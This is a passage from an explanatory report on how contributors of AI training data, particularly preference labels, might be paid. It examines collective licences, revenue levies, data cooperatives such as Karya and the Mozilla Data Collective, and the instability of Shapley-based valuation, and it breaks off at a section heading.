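A, B and C could use a similar rule. Suppose their society gives half the fee to each of the two communities, and each community divides its half equally. If the fee is $90 and there are no running costs, A and B get $22.50 each and C gets $45. This is close to the Shapley values of $20, $20 and $50, and it doesn't require training a model on part of the data. The rule also limits the harm from duplicate accounts. If B opens a second account, B's share rises to $30 and A's falls to $15, but C still gets $45.

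The resemblance to the Shapley value is partly luck, because the communities might not agree on equal halves. If they divided the fee by headcount, everyone would get $30. A and B would both prefer that, and they could outvote C.

The largest payment to authors so far, Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of claims over pirated books, also pays an equal share for each work, however well it sold. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Bartz Class Counsels says payouts on or before Nov. 15* (2026) reports an initial payout of $2,203.56 per work and estimates that a second will bring the total to a little over $3,000. The settlement is compensation for past copying, not a licence, but it shows that a flat sum per work can be practical even when dividing more than a billion dollars.

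### Compulsory licences and levies

Voluntary societies can't reach everyone, so some governments and campaigners want the law to require payment. A compulsory licence lets developers use works without asking, in return for a fee. A levy takes a percentage of developers' revenue, and nobody has to show whose work they used. Most current proposals combine the two.

In December 2025, a working paper from India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed a mandatory payment for AI training, linked to developers' revenue. Collecting bodies would distribute the money to registered rightsholders. Bot Populi's *who pays for the commons* supports charging developers on their revenue instead of when they train a model, but objects that the plan ignores the shared public knowledge that models are also trained on. Creators who hadn't registered would presumably get nothing either.

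Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI developer Mistral, has suggested that every company selling AI models in Europe, including Mistral, should pay a levy of 1 to 1.5 percent of its revenue, according to European Business Magazine's *Mistral Wants to Pay Europe for Its Content*. In return, developers would be protected from liability for training on material they found online. ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy* reports that the money would go to a central European fund for new content and the cultural sectors, so it might never reach the people whose work trained the models.

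Open Future, a European policy group, published a more detailed plan for the payment, *Sharing the Value of AI training*, in November 2026 after consulting Mistral and other developers.

1. A company owes money once it sells access in the EU to a model trained on publicly available content, wherever it is based and wherever it trained the model.
2. It pays a percentage of its EU revenue from model access into a single European fund. Research and the release of open-source models are exempt, but selling access to an open-source model is not.
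3. Rightsholders can no longer opt out of training on publicly available content. To keep control of their work, they have to put it behind a paywall or another access barrier.
4. The larger part of the fund goes to creators and rightsholders through collecting societies, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. They cannot sign away their claim to payment.
5. A fixed share goes to institutions that look after public content, such as libraries, archives, open knowledge projects and public broadcasters.

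Open Future has not yet proposed the size of these shares.

The European Parliament was more cautious in its resolution of 10 March 2026, which asked the European Commission to help rightsholders and developers reach voluntary collective licences, sector by sector. It also wanted developers to disclose fully what they train on, and courts to presume infringement if they don't, unless they can prove otherwise. Axel Voss, the member who drafted the underlying report, had suggested an interim flat fee of 5 to 7 percent of global revenue. Open Future's *Licensing, Levies, and the Limits of Copyright* criticised Voss for not specifying whose revenue would count, or from which activities.

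The revenue a levy applies to matters as much as the percentage. Suppose a developer earns €5 billion worldwide, including €1 billion in Europe. A levy of 1 to 1.5 percent on European revenue would raise €10 million to €15 million. Voss's rate, applied to global revenue, would raise €250 million to €350 million, more than 20 times as much.

The main objection to compulsory schemes is that creators lose the right to refuse. European Business Magazine compared Mistral's plan to a compulsory purchase order. Wolters Kluwer raises a related legal problem under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. The convention allows exceptions to copyright only in certain special cases, and only if they don't conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm the author's interests. A licence covering everything a model might train on may be too broad to count as a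 special case. It has a better chance of meeting the condition on normal exploitation, because each work in a huge dataset earns too little to make individual payments practical, so its owner loses no important source of income.

An extended collective licence lets owners opt out, but opting out may have little effect once a developer has trained the model. Spain published a draft decree for such a licence in November 2024 and withdrew it two months later after authors' organisations objected. The second part of Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* points out that the decree gave developers ten working days to stop using a work after its owner opted out, but didn't explain how to remove it from a finished model. Norway avoids this problem by applying withdrawals only to future training. The second part also warns that developers with direct licences might pay twice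 for the same work, and that under national schemes they would need a different licence for every country. It concludes that shared technical systems for finding and licensing works might do more good than new laws.

### Fees that reach publishers and not authors

Elena Izyumenko, a law professor in Amsterdam, argued in October 2026 that payments made in the name of creators' human rights may leave creators with little or nothing (summarised in Rijo, 2026, *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*). Authors, musicians and film-makers often transfer their rights to publishers, labels and studios, so stronger copyright mostly benefits those companies. The training-data deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas catalogued mostly fit this pattern.

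Defenders of collective licensing can reply that it protects authors better than private deals, in which the publisher decides whether to share anything. In Norway, authors' organisations negotiate the percentages directly with publishers, and journalists got half of the AI money even though their employers run the newspapers. Open Future's plan would go further by reserving a share for authors and performers that no contract could take away.

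How well these protections work depends on their details. Open Future has not specified the authors' share, and the half share for journalists was worse than what they had already won for university copying. Money from a general cultural levy might not reach the creators at all. Izyumenko also examined a legal right to a small payment for each creator, and found a weakness in every proposed remedy.

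With alignment feedback, the vendor would be the intermediary. If a developer paid a licence fee to Mercor or Scale AI, copyright law would not require the vendor to share it with annotators. The money would have to go through an organisation that represents them, or through a data cooperative.

### Would it work for preference labels?

Collecting societies can charge because their members own something that buyers may not copy without permission. Most people who supply preference labels probably own nothing of that kind. Copyright protects original expression, not effort. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that an ordinary telephone directory lacked the small amount of creativity the law requires. EU law requires a work to be the author's own intellectual creation. Choosing the better of two responses is unlikely to pass either test, however much thought went into it, because the label records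 only the choice. A rewritten answer or a page of principles has a much better chance. The EU also gives database makers a separate right, but it belongs to whoever invested in the collection, normally the vendor or the developer.

Even contributors whose feedback qualifies seldom keep their rights. Vendors' contracts usually assign everything a worker produces to the vendor or its client, and a chatbot's terms of service usually let the developer use what people type.

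Copyright may not be a firm basis for charging developers even when it clearly exists, because EU law allows some copying for text and data mining without permission. *Licensing works for AI* (Still, 2026) examines whether Nordic collecting societies break their legal duties when their AI licences include uses that these exceptions make free.

Another difference is that the newspaper articles existed before anyone wanted to train a model on them. If the publishers refuse to sell, the Library can't hire other people to write the same archive. Preference labels don't exist until a developer orders them, so a developer that dislikes a society's price can usually recruit people outside it. C's community might be able to hold out for a higher fee, but A's couldn't unless B joined too.

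A collective fee might add to an hourly wage, but it couldn't replace one. Norwegian journalists already have salaries, so 3,000 kroner before Christmas is a bonus. If the fee replaced an annotator's wage, the annotator would have no other income from the work. If a developer paid $360,000 a year for a licence to Community Alignment, and running costs took a tenth, each of 3,600 annotators would get $90, which some of them earned in an hour.

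Dividing the money would be easier than it is for books or songs. A vendor already knows who supplied each label, how long they worked and where to send the payment, so a collecting society wouldn't need surveys to estimate whose work the buyer had used. It could publish a rule that divides the fee by hours worked or labels supplied, with a fixed share for each language or country.

The developer still lacks a legal reason to pay, but that reason doesn't have to be copyright. The simplest alternative is a contract that promises contributors a share of later revenue. Schibsted, a Norwegian media group, gives its editorial staff 6,000 kroner a year from a deal that lets OpenAI use their content (Silvola, 2025, *Millionavtale med OpenAI gir Schibsted-journalister 6000 kroner i året*). A vendor could offer annotators similar terms, but few annotators could demand them alone.

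A collective agreement could set the same terms for everyone. Hollywood screenwriters write to order and the studio normally owns the script from the start, but their union has negotiated residuals, which are further payments when the film or programme is shown again. Annotators could similarly ask for a payment each time a developer trained a new model on their labels. But many annotators are independent contractors, who generally have no legal right to bargain collectively in the United States and may break competition law if they agree on a price.

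A levy would avoid both problems, because the law would create the claim to payment. Open Future's plan already reserves money for libraries and archives that look after works without necessarily owning the rights to them, and a legislature could add feedback contributors to the list. The legislature would have to decide who counts, since millions of chatbot users have clicked a thumbs-up. Counting paid hours would be a workable test, though it would exclude volunteers.

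A levy would also do little to encourage developers to collect more human feedback. A study for the European Parliament (2025) argues that payments to creators should sustain the flow of new, high-quality data, not insure their income from past work. For preference labels, that flow depends mostly on what developers offer to pay for the next batch. A developer would owe the same levy on its revenue whether it hired thousands of annotators or replaced them all with AI raters, so the levy could support annotators who lost their jobs but would give the developer no reason to keep them.

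## Data cooperatives and community ownership: what has been tried

A data cooperative is an organisation that its contributors own or govern. It pools their data, bargains for them and shares the proceeds. Unlike a levy, it doesn't need a new law, and its members can sell their data under contract even if copyright doesn't protect it. They can also decide how to divide the money.

### The case for letting contributors choose

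In the running example, C gets $30 under equal shares, $50 under the Shapley value and $60 under the least core. Each rule reflects a reasonable idea of fairness, and measuring the feedback cannot show which is right. Supporters of cooperatives can argue that the contributors should therefore choose, since the money is theirs. A developer choosing for them would be tempted by a rule that leaves much of the money unpaid.

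Ownership also lets contributors earn from later sales. Policy Circle's *AI training data raises a worker ownership question* describes a garment factory in Karur, India, where 60 of the 200 workers wear cameras on the job. One of them earns an extra 10,000 rupees a month this way. Whoever owns the video can license it for years, and the worker gets nothing more.

Some contributors care more about how a buyer uses their data than about the fee. In *Who Gets to Own the Data That Builds AI?* (Cullen, 2026), Mozilla Data Collective founder E.M. Lewis-Jong says that some dataset owners wanted a commercial licence fee, while others wanted to know what the buyer planned to do with the data, or would provide it in exchange for free use of the model.

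Project Liberty Institute's *Data Co-ops as a Scalable Alternative to the Centralized Digital Economy* (2025) adds that individual data rights aren't enough because data gets its real value from pooling, and that shared ownership encourages people to supply good data. That incentive weakens as a cooperative grows. If 1,000 members split the revenue equally, a member whose extra care raises it by $10 gets one cent of the gain.

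Members also have to agree on a rule, and a simple majority vote may never settle on one. A and B could vote to split the $90 equally and leave C with nothing. C could then offer A $60 and keep $30, and B could respond by offering C $45. For any split, two of the three members can find another that they both prefer. A cooperative can avoid this by writing the rule into its statutes and requiring a large majority to change it.

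It helps to agree on the rule before anyone knows whose feedback will turn out to be rare. If each member is equally likely to end up as A, B or C, every rule that pays out the full $90 gives each member an average of $30, so cautious members would choose equal shares. But whoever ends up as C may want to renegotiate later.

### Karya: wages first, then royalties

Karya, a nonprofit based in Bengaluru, pays people in India to produce AI training data and gives them the proceeds when it resells the data. It isn't a cooperative. According to a 2023 article in Time, a US nonprofit controls two Indian entities, one nonprofit and one for-profit, and the for-profit must donate any profits to the nonprofit after paying workers. In *A conversation with Manu Chopra of Karya* (Samarthya-Howard, 2025), Chopra, the chief executive, says that workers own the data "in principle".

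Chopra gave an example of how the money moves.

1. Google pays $100 for a dataset. On average, $75 of that goes to the workers as wages and $25 covers Karya's costs.
2. Karya offers the same dataset to other buyers.
3. Microsoft buys a copy for $100, and all of it goes to the workers as royalties.

Karya divides a dataset's royalties in proportion to the hours each person worked on it, so everyone gets the same royalty per hour, and the amount depends on sales. Nobody has to measure how much each recording contributed to a model, but a speaker of a rare dialect gets no more per hour than the dataset's other contributors.

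One resale raises the workers' total from $75 to $175. But the first buyer has to accept that rivals can buy the data too, and Chopra said a buyer who wants exclusive rights pays about ten times as much. If workers got 75 percent of an exclusive $1,000 sale, they would have $750 at once. A non-exclusive dataset would have to be resold seven times to earn them more.

Karya pays at least $5 an hour, nearly 20 times the Indian minimum wage. Chandrika, a teacher in a village in Karnataka, earned $31.30 for about six hours of reading aloud in Kannada and was due a 50 percent bonus once Karya had checked the recordings. After bus fares, her teaching job left her with about the same amount each month.

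By 2023, according to Chopra, Karya had paid $116,000 in royalties to around 4,000 workers and nearly $800,000 in wages to some 30,000. If Karya had been selling on the terms Chopra later described, the first buyers would have paid about $1.07 million for that work, and resales would have brought in roughly a ninth of that. None of the villagers Time met had received a royalty, though most had just started. Chopra explained that Karya had only recently built up enough data to attract second buyers.

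Karya's own figures for July 2026 list $4.42 million in total wages and more than 200,000 workers, but no total for royalties. Policy Circle calls the royalty payments thin and reports that commercial firms would rather buy data outright than track continuing claims.

Some of Karya's largest projects can't produce much in royalties because the datasets are free to download. Nearly 48,000 people contributed to Project Vaani, a collection of Indian dialects, and Karya announced in *End of The Year 2025* (2025) that the collection would be open-sourced. Chopra defends such projects on the grounds that the workers still get their wages and that free data helps developers build tools in languages the market neglects.

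Karya began mainly with speech but now also handles alignment feedback. Karya (2024) listed reinforcement learning from human feedback among its workers' tasks. In 2026 its workers and subject experts were judging answers from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in seven Indian languages. Judgments made to test a model count as alignment feedback only if the developer also trains on them, but the work is much the same.

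Royalties will probably be harder to earn on alignment feedback than on speech recordings. A recording of someone reading Kannada is useful to any company building a speech system, but a comparison of two answers from one developer's model is less useful to that developer's rivals, and the developer may not want them to have it.

### Mozilla Data Collective: the uploader sets the terms

The Mozilla Data Collective is an online platform where organisations and individuals publish datasets under licences they choose. They can share openly, ask for attribution, restrict use to research or to certain regions, or charge a fee. The platform launched in November 2025 with more than 30,000 hours of speech that Mozilla had collected in 300 languages (Axios, *Mozilla establishes AI data-sharing collective*, 2025).

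The platform is now a British company with a social mission. The Mozilla Foundation (2026) has committed up to $10 million to it and had spent $5 million by May 2026. By the foundation's count, more than 190 organisations had shared over 600 datasets by then, including oral histories from Cameroon and Romansh newspapers from Switzerland. These are recordings and texts, not preference labels, but the same terms could cover a set of labels.

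Sellers keep the whole licence fee, and buyers pay the platform another 5 percent. The platform would need $100 million in sales for its fees to match the $5 million the foundation had already spent. Paid licensing opened on 30 July 2026, according to Digital Humanities Now's *Mozilla Data Collective*, so it is too early to judge demand.

Uploaders to the Mozilla Data Collective keep the whole fee, but the people who made the data aren't guaranteed a share. The first sellers included Karya, which has a rule for passing money on, and Pangeanic, a commercial data provider. The platform says uploaders can govern their data as an individual, a cooperative, a trust "or something else", so each community chooses its own rule for dividing the money. Lewis-Jong told Cullen that the platform had turned down profitable work that would have broken its rules on paying data workers.

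Some African language communities use licences to charge outsiders without dividing the money among individuals. Under the Esethu Framework, African companies can use a dataset commercially for free, while other companies pay a fee that funds more data collection. The Nwulite Obodo licence, or NOODL, is free for users in developing countries but can require others to pay royalties, share infrastructure or give something else of value, as Bot Populi explains. Open Future's *NOODL An innovation in open data licensing* (2026) calls the licence an experiment because it covers only one dataset so far, but argues that its significance doesn't depend on the number of users.

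Spending the fees on more data avoids hundreds of tiny payments and any dispute over individual shares. It suits people who want AI to work in their language, but does little for people who need the income.

### READ-COOP: members who want the tool

READ-COOP is a European cooperative that runs Transkribus, software that reads handwriting and print in scanned historical documents. *The artificial intelligence cooperative* (Terras, Anzinger, Gooding and colleagues, 2025) traces its growth from a research project with European Commission funding. In October 2024, the cooperative had 227 members in 30 countries and 235,000 registered user accounts, and Transkribus had processed 90 million images.

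Members own READ-COOP and take part in its decisions. They mainly share the software, which their own field needs, so the cooperative doesn't have to persuade an AI company to buy anyone's data. Members who answered a questionnaire were highly satisfied with how it is run. The study also drew on its authors' reflections on their own work with the cooperative, so it isn't an outside assessment. They acknowledge that READ-COOP may be an outlier.

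The cooperative handles historical documents, not alignment feedback, but hospitals that wanted a shared model could pool their doctors' corrections in the same way.

### Driver's Seat and LunaDNA: promises of a share in profits

Driver's Seat, a US cooperative founded in 2019, pooled work records from ride-hail and delivery drivers. Its app logged their time, miles and pay and showed them when and where they could earn the most. It also sold the data to local and state governments for planning and policy, according to DRK Foundation's *Driver's Seat*. Member drivers were eligible for a share of the profits and could serve on the elected board, according to the Rockefeller Foundation.

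By March 2024, the cooperative's entry in the Platform Co-op Directory listed ten members, described its stage as "reflection and introspection", and named finding funding and competing for market share as its main difficulties. The app could be useful to a driver from the first day, but the driver could receive a share of profits only if the cooperative became profitable.

LunaDNA, a US health-data company, paid people in shares for their data. Xconomy's *LunaDNA Offers Stock for Data in Bid to Build Research Database* describes an offering of more than 714 million shares at 7 cents each. A complete genome earned 300 shares, or $21, and 20 days of nutrition-tracker records earned two shares, or 14 cents. Researchers would pay to use the database, and members would get dividends in proportion to their shares if the company made money.

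This price list let LunaDNA set different values for different kinds of data without measuring what each person's data added. The drawback is that a genome from someone with a rare disease earned the same as any other. The dividends would also have been small. If LunaDNA had issued all the shares and paid out $1 million, a person with 300 shares would have received 42 cents.

Members had less control than the word "shareholder" suggests. The company could change the terms on which it had accepted their data, and members could withdraw their data but not vote against the change.

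LunaDNA reported that its expenses had exceeded its revenues and that it had no cash or liquid assets on 30 June 2022. It closed in January 2024, according to RARE Daily's *LunaDNA Shutting Down* (2024). Its members had given their data in return for a claim on profits, so they bore the risk of failure.

A third US organisation, Savvy Cooperative, sells something closer to feedback. According to the Mozilla Foundation, patients share their experiences and opinions with companies, and the cooperative's members own the business and vote on how to run it. They earn fees for taking part, so their income doesn't depend on dividends.

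### Yupp and Codatta: credits and tokens

Yupp collected preference labels on a large scale, but investors, not users, owned it. It opened in June 2025 with $33 million in funding led by a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to SiliconANGLE's *Yupp launches with $33M to build crypto-incentivized AI evaluation platform* (2025). Users typed a question, saw answers from several models side by side and chose one. Yupp hoped to sell those choices to AI developers.

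Users spent credits to ask questions and earned them back by rating the answers, with more credits for better feedback. Later in 2025, some could convert credits into money, according to Failory's *Paid to use AI*. So for most people, the reward was probably access to models they would otherwise have had to pay for.

Yupp signed up 1.3 million users and closed within a year of launching. TechCrunch's *Yupp.ai shuts down less than a year after launching with $33M* reports that the founders blamed weak demand and the rapid improvement of AI models. Developers were also turning to hired experts for feedback. A cooperative with the same product would have faced the same market, and would probably have found it harder to raise $33 million.

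Codatta, a token-based project, has designed a way to pay contributors each time an AI product uses their data. Codatta's *Royalty Engine* sets out the calculation. For every use, the software records which data the product used and how much of it, looks up the price, and divides the fee according to who owned the data at that moment. A share may go to a common treasury. The software saves each version of the prices and the dataset, so anyone with access can repeat the calculation.

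This describes a design and reports no payments. The design makes the bookkeeping easier to check, but someone still has to set the prices, and the company using the data has to report its use. It also suits a product that looks up individual records more than it suits a model trained on preference labels, because no answer from such a model "uses" one person's label.

### Small sums and scarce buyers

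Money spread over many contributors usually comes to little per person. The first two rows below use Karya's own figures. The third shows what Yupp's users would have received if the company had given them the entire $33 million it raised from investors.

| Money | Total | People | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karya's royalties by 2023 | $116,000 | About 4,000 | $29 |
| Karya's wages by July 2026 | $4.42 million | More than 200,000 | Less than $22.10 |
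| Yupp's funding | $33 million | 1.3 million | $25 |

Chopra answers that Karya offers extra income, not a permanent job. In 2023 it planned to stop giving workers tasks once they had earned $1,500 so that others could have a turn, but nobody had yet earned enough for the limit to matter. Since then a few people have earned more than that, including one in Andhra Pradesh who had made $2,762 by July 2026. Karya estimates that its work raised workers' annual incomes by an average of 25.8 percent in 2025–26, compared with a baseline that workers reported themselves.

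At $5 an hour, $22 is less than four and a half hours' work, so the problem for Karya's workers is too few hours rather than low hourly pay. Chopra told Time that millions of people would gladly sign up and that the bottleneck was finding clients. He thought more companies would come once they knew how badly other data vendors treat workers. By Karya's count, wages grew 6.8-fold from 2024 to 2025, but the number of workers also rose quickly.

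Lewis-Jong's answer to the shortage of buyers is to sell data that buyers can't get elsewhere. Lewis-Jong estimates that the internet's ten most common languages account for 80 percent of its content, so developers who want to serve speakers of other languages need partners in those communities. This is a good strategy for people in C's position, but A and B supply knowledge that the developer can find in many places, and owning their data together doesn't make it rare.

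### What it costs to run

Karya spends more of its income on running costs than Kopinor, the Norwegian collecting society, which spent 10.4 percent in 2025. Chopra put Karya's costs at a quarter of what clients pay, while Karya reports on its website that 81 percent of revenue from data contracts went to wages in one recent year. The comparison is unfair to Karya, which also has to recruit people, train them and check their work.

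Neither of Karya's figures includes everything that donors pay for. In 2023, grants covered the salaries of all 24 full-time employees. Two grants that Chopra mentioned in 2025, $2.1 million from the Gates Foundation and $1 million from Google.org, together equal 70 percent of all the wages Karya had paid by July 2026. Chopra says donors prefer this arrangement because clients pay the wages and grants can go towards expanding the organisation. The arrangement leaves Karya vulnerable if donors lose interest.

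Mozilla's platform has similar costs. Its staff review every organisation and dataset before accepting them, and it employs lawyers in several countries. Lewis-Jong admits that this is expensive to do properly, but regards checks on consent as part of the product and hopes to automate more of them. In SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI's data economy around trust* (2026), Lewis-Jong argues that nonprofits have difficulty building large systems, that investors press start-ups to grow, and that a social enterprise avoids both problems.

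Policy Circle warns that workers' claims get harder to track once a buyer has mixed their data with other datasets and trained a model on it. Karya's rule avoids much of this difficulty because workers are owed a royalty when someone buys the dataset, however the buyer uses it. But they get nothing extra if the first buyer trains ten more models on the same data.

### Who votes, and what newcomers get

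Most people who use a cooperative's services may not want to spend time running it. READ-COOP had about one member for every thousand registered accounts, though many of those accounts may belong to people who tried the software once. If a cooperative of annotators had the same ratio, a few people would decide how to divide everyone's money. A small, committed group might still make better decisions than a large membership that took little interest.

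Project Liberty Institute suggests that cooperatives form networks instead of growing into single large organisations. Members of a small local group are more likely to know one another and to vote. The groups would still have to divide the revenue from any sale they made together. If A and B formed one cooperative and C another, the two cooperatives would have to agree on how to split the $90 before A and B could divide their share.

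Founders and newcomers also have different interests. If B joined A and C, only A would lose under the Shapley value, but both founders would lose under equal shares, because each one's share would fall from $45 to $30.

LunaDNA gave every new contributor shares in the same pool. Dawn Barry, one of its founders, told Xconomy that "the more people that come in, the more value is created" and shared. But existing members' dividends fall unless profits grow as fast as the number of shares. Profits may grow that fast when newcomers contribute different data, but not when they repeat what the pool already contains.

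The company could also change how many shares each type of data earned, and LunaDNA's *Will the Shares per Data Type Table change over time?* explains that changes would not be retroactive. If it had halved the reward for a genome, early members would have kept 300 shares while newcomers got 150. Early members can fairly ask for some reward for joining when the project might fail, but letting them permanently keep twice as many shares for the same data would put newcomers at a large disadvantage.

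Karya's royalties avoid dilution because each dataset has its own list of contributors, and people who join later receive royalties only from the datasets they work on. Preference labels are harder to divide this way, since a founder's first thousand comparisons may be nearly useless until later members supply enough for a reward model to learn from. If the cooperative treated those comparisons as a separate dataset, the founder might earn almost nothing from labels that later became valuable.

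Dividing every sale in proportion to members' total hours would solve that problem, but newcomers would then share their revenue with people whose labels are for models nobody uses any more. A cooperative could compromise by counting old hours for less each year. Its members would have to agree on the rate, and the founders would probably vote on it before most newcomers had joined.

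## Can anyone's contribution be measured well enough to pay on?

A cooperative can divide its income by any rule its members accept, such as hours worked. Leave-one-out pay and the Shapley value also need a trusted figure for v. In the example of A, B and C, the developer already had a dollar value for every coalition. A real developer has to train models, test them and convert the scores into money, and can reasonably do each of these in several ways. Contributors have good reason to trust the payments only if those different ways produce similar amounts.

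### Choices that change the payments but not the model

In *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, Diehl and Wilson (2025) studied choices that don't affect the finished model but change what each contributor gets. Semivalues are a family of measures that includes leave-one-out, the Shapley value and the Banzhaf value.

The developer has to choose how to value coalitions that are too small to train on. The Shapley value depends partly on what a person adds to a group of two or three, though nobody would train a real model on so little data. The developer could use a simpler training method for small groups, or treat their data as worthless. OpenDataVal, a software package for data valuation, ignores groups of fewer than five data points by default. Suppose the developer in the running example decides that a usable model needs all three people's labels. Then v is zero for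 every smaller coalition, and each person gets $30. C gets $20 less than before, although the finished model is the same and still worth $90.

The scale of the test score also affects pay, because the Shapley value depends on the size of the differences between scores. A developer choosing between models only needs to know which one scores higher, so any scale that keeps the order works for that purpose. For models that predict numbers, mean squared error and its square root always rank models in the same order. If one contributor cuts the root error from 10 to 6 and the next cuts it to 4, the first made two thirds of the improvement. Squared error falls from 100 to 36 to 16, so by that measure the first made 76 percent of it. In the running example, a new scale might leave the worst model at $0 and the best at $90 but raise the $30 models to $60. A and B would then get $25 each, and C would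 get $40 instead of $50.

A developer also has to decide how bad different mistakes are. Diehl and Wilson scored models that sort cases into two classes by taking the rate of correct detections and subtracting a multiple of the rate of false alarms. The right multiple depends on how bad a false alarm is, which people seldom agree on. A chatbot's developer makes a similar choice when deciding how many needless refusals to accept to prevent one harmful answer.

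Diehl and Wilson tested these choices one at a time on five public datasets, treating each data point as a contributor. They tried every cut-off for small groups up to a tenth of the dataset, compared squared error with its square root, and varied the weight on false alarms from 1 to 1.5. On a credit dataset, changing the cut-off moved the median data point's Shapley payout by about five times the average payout, and some payouts by as much as 15 times. If the average were $100, a typical contributor could gain or lose $500. Some data points have negative values, which lower the average and probably make these swings look larger. Even so, such payments would be hard to defend to the people who receive them.

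Other measures avoid some of these problems. Leave-one-out doesn't use small coalitions, and rescaling the score doesn't change its ranking of contributors, but it pays A and B nothing. The Banzhaf value gives small coalitions little weight, so the cut-off hardly affected its rankings. The other two choices changed its rankings about as much as they changed Shapley rankings.

*On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem with everyday test scores. The study ranked the data points in eight small datasets by Shapley value, once using accuracy and once using F1, a common alternative that ignores correctly rejected cases. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The correlations ranged from 0.95 on one dataset to −0.47 on another, where points that ranked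 high under one score tended to rank low under the other. Banzhaf rankings usually agreed better between these two scores. But between accuracy and log loss, which also accounts for the model's confidence, the highest Banzhaf correlation on any dataset was 0.38.

### A valuer with a favourite

If several choices are defensible, whoever does the valuation can pick the one that favours a particular group. Diehl and Wilson show that finding that choice takes little extra work. The valuer trains models on random coalitions once and records the average score for each coalition size, with and without each contributor. To try a different cut-off for small coalitions, the valuer replaces the averages for sizes below it with the score of an untrained model and recomputes the totals without further training. A similar shortcut works for the weight on false alarms, because the score changes linearly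 with that weight.

Diehl and Wilson drew 100 random groups, each a tenth of the data, from each dataset and found that a biased valuer could raise the total for a whole group, so gains and losses within a group need not cancel out. A developer might want to do this if a contributor was its own subsidiary, or if it wanted to pay less to people who had organised a boycott. It could give a respectable reason for each choice, and outsiders would have trouble proving bias.

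An honest valuer has to make the same choices of cut-off and scale. The Shapley conditions don't determine which cut-off or scale is right, because they apply only once the value function v is fixed.

### Data dividends

The problem came up earlier in work on data dividends, which would pay people a share of AI profits for data that companies have already used. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called for one in 2019. *Sharing the Winnings of AI with Data Dividends* (Vincent and Hecht, 2023) simulated how the money might be divided.

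One experiment used artificial data in which each data point stood for one person's contribution, and valued the points in batches of 200. It used Beta Shapley, a version of the Shapley value that lets the designer choose which coalition sizes count most. A person's value is roughly what they add to 25 others when small coalitions count most, or to 175 others when large ones do. The most valuable person added 7.34 percentage points of accuracy under the small-coalition setting and 0.7 under the large-coalition setting. With 16 categories to tell apart instead of two, the top value under the small-coalition setting fell to 2.90, while the values under the large-coalition setting spread further apart.

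Some people's data made the model worse, and Vincent and Hecht assumed that a dividend shouldn't leave anyone in debt. So they compared three ways to turn values into payments. Suppose three people have values of 3, 1 and −1, and there is $6,000 to divide.

| Rule | Value 3 | Value 1 | Value −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise all values until the lowest is zero | $4,000 | $2,000 | $0 |
| Count negative values as zero | $4,500 | $1,500 | $0 |
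| Pay everyone with a positive value equally | $3,000 | $3,000 | $0 |

In the simulations, which had many more people, raising all the values generally gave the most equal payments, and counting negative values as zero gave very unequal ones. But raising all the values makes everyone's pay depend on the worst contributor. If someone with a value of −5 joined, the person with a value of 3 would get only a third more than the person with a value of 1, instead of twice as much. Payments were also more unequal when large coalitions counted most, probably because most people's values were then close to zero and more of them were negative.

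Vincent and Hecht then matched payments averaging $2,000 with a sample of US household incomes. They measured inequality by the Hoover index, the share of all income that would have to change hands to make incomes equal. Giving each household $2,000 would lower the index by 0.007, and giving $4,000 to each household in the poorer half would lower it by 0.014. A very unequal dividend could lower it about as much as the targeted payments if the most valuable data came from poor households, but could increase inequality if that data came from rich ones. They thought an increase was more likely without a deliberate effort to prevent it, because computer systems often work worse for marginalised people.

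### Who counts as one contributor

Vincent and Hecht recommend valuing groups instead of individuals. If all Californians joined one of ten data coalitions, leave-one-out values would take ten experiments and exact Shapley values would take 1,024, however many people belonged to each coalition. In their simulations, payments to a small number of groups were also fairly equal, and the treatment of negative values made less difference. This is partly because the simulated groups were all the same size and drew on the same kind of artificial data. Real communities differ in both respects. Each would also still have to divide its payment among its members.

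Grouping people also changes how the money is divided among them. If A and B count as one player in the running example, that player adds $30 when it joins before C and $60 when it joins after, an average of $45. C's amounts are the same. The table shows the Shapley shares under three ways of defining the players.

| Players | Shares |
|---|---|
| A, B and C separately | A $20, B $20, C $50 |
| A and B as one player, C separately | A and B $45 together, C $45 |
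| A and C as one player, B separately | A and C $75 together, B $15 |

A and B together get $40 if they count as two players and $45 if they count as one, while C's pay falls from $50 to $45, even though the labels and v stay the same. Leave-one-out pay is even more sensitive to this grouping, since the combined pay of A and B rises from nothing to $60.

A real dataset can be grouped in many more ways. A developer who trains a model on Community Alignment could treat each annotator as a player, or each country, language or age group. A young Brazilian annotator belongs to several of these groups and could be paid a different amount under each grouping. Existing organisations are an obvious way to group people, but they can merge or split to increase their pay, much as individuals can open duplicate accounts.

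### Training is partly random

Even if everyone agreed on the score and the players, two valuations could give different answers. Neural networks usually start from random numbers and process their training data in random order, so training twice on the same data gives two slightly different models. In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia (2022) valued images from a standard collection in five runs that differed only in these random choices. Among 20 images they examined, the average rank correlation between runs was about 0.001 for leave-one-out and 0.038 for the Shapley value, so one run's ranking gave almost no information about the next. Five of the 20 images had wrong labels, and even those didn't stand out reliably.

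Rough arithmetic shows why individual contributions are so hard to detect. Suppose a developer has 80,000 interchangeable comparisons, and accuracy follows the curve fitted by Bai and colleagues, with a natural logarithm. Someone who supplied 100 of the comparisons raised accuracy by about 0.002 percentage points. Suppose also that random differences between training runs have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, about a hundred times that person's effect. To estimate the effect with a standard error half as large as the effect itself, the developer would need about 90,000 runs with the person's comparisons and as many without. A group that supplied a fifth of the comparisons raised accuracy by about 0.33 points, and three runs of each kind would give the same relative precision.

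A developer could make the calculation repeatable by fixing the random choices in advance, but would pay different people under another, equally valid set of choices. Wang and Jia recommend the Banzhaf value because they proved that it tolerates more noise than any other semivalue before the ranking of two clearly different contributors can change. That helps a developer who wants a ranking, for example to find bad data, but it doesn't make the payment amounts right.

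### Finding bad labels is easier than pricing good ones

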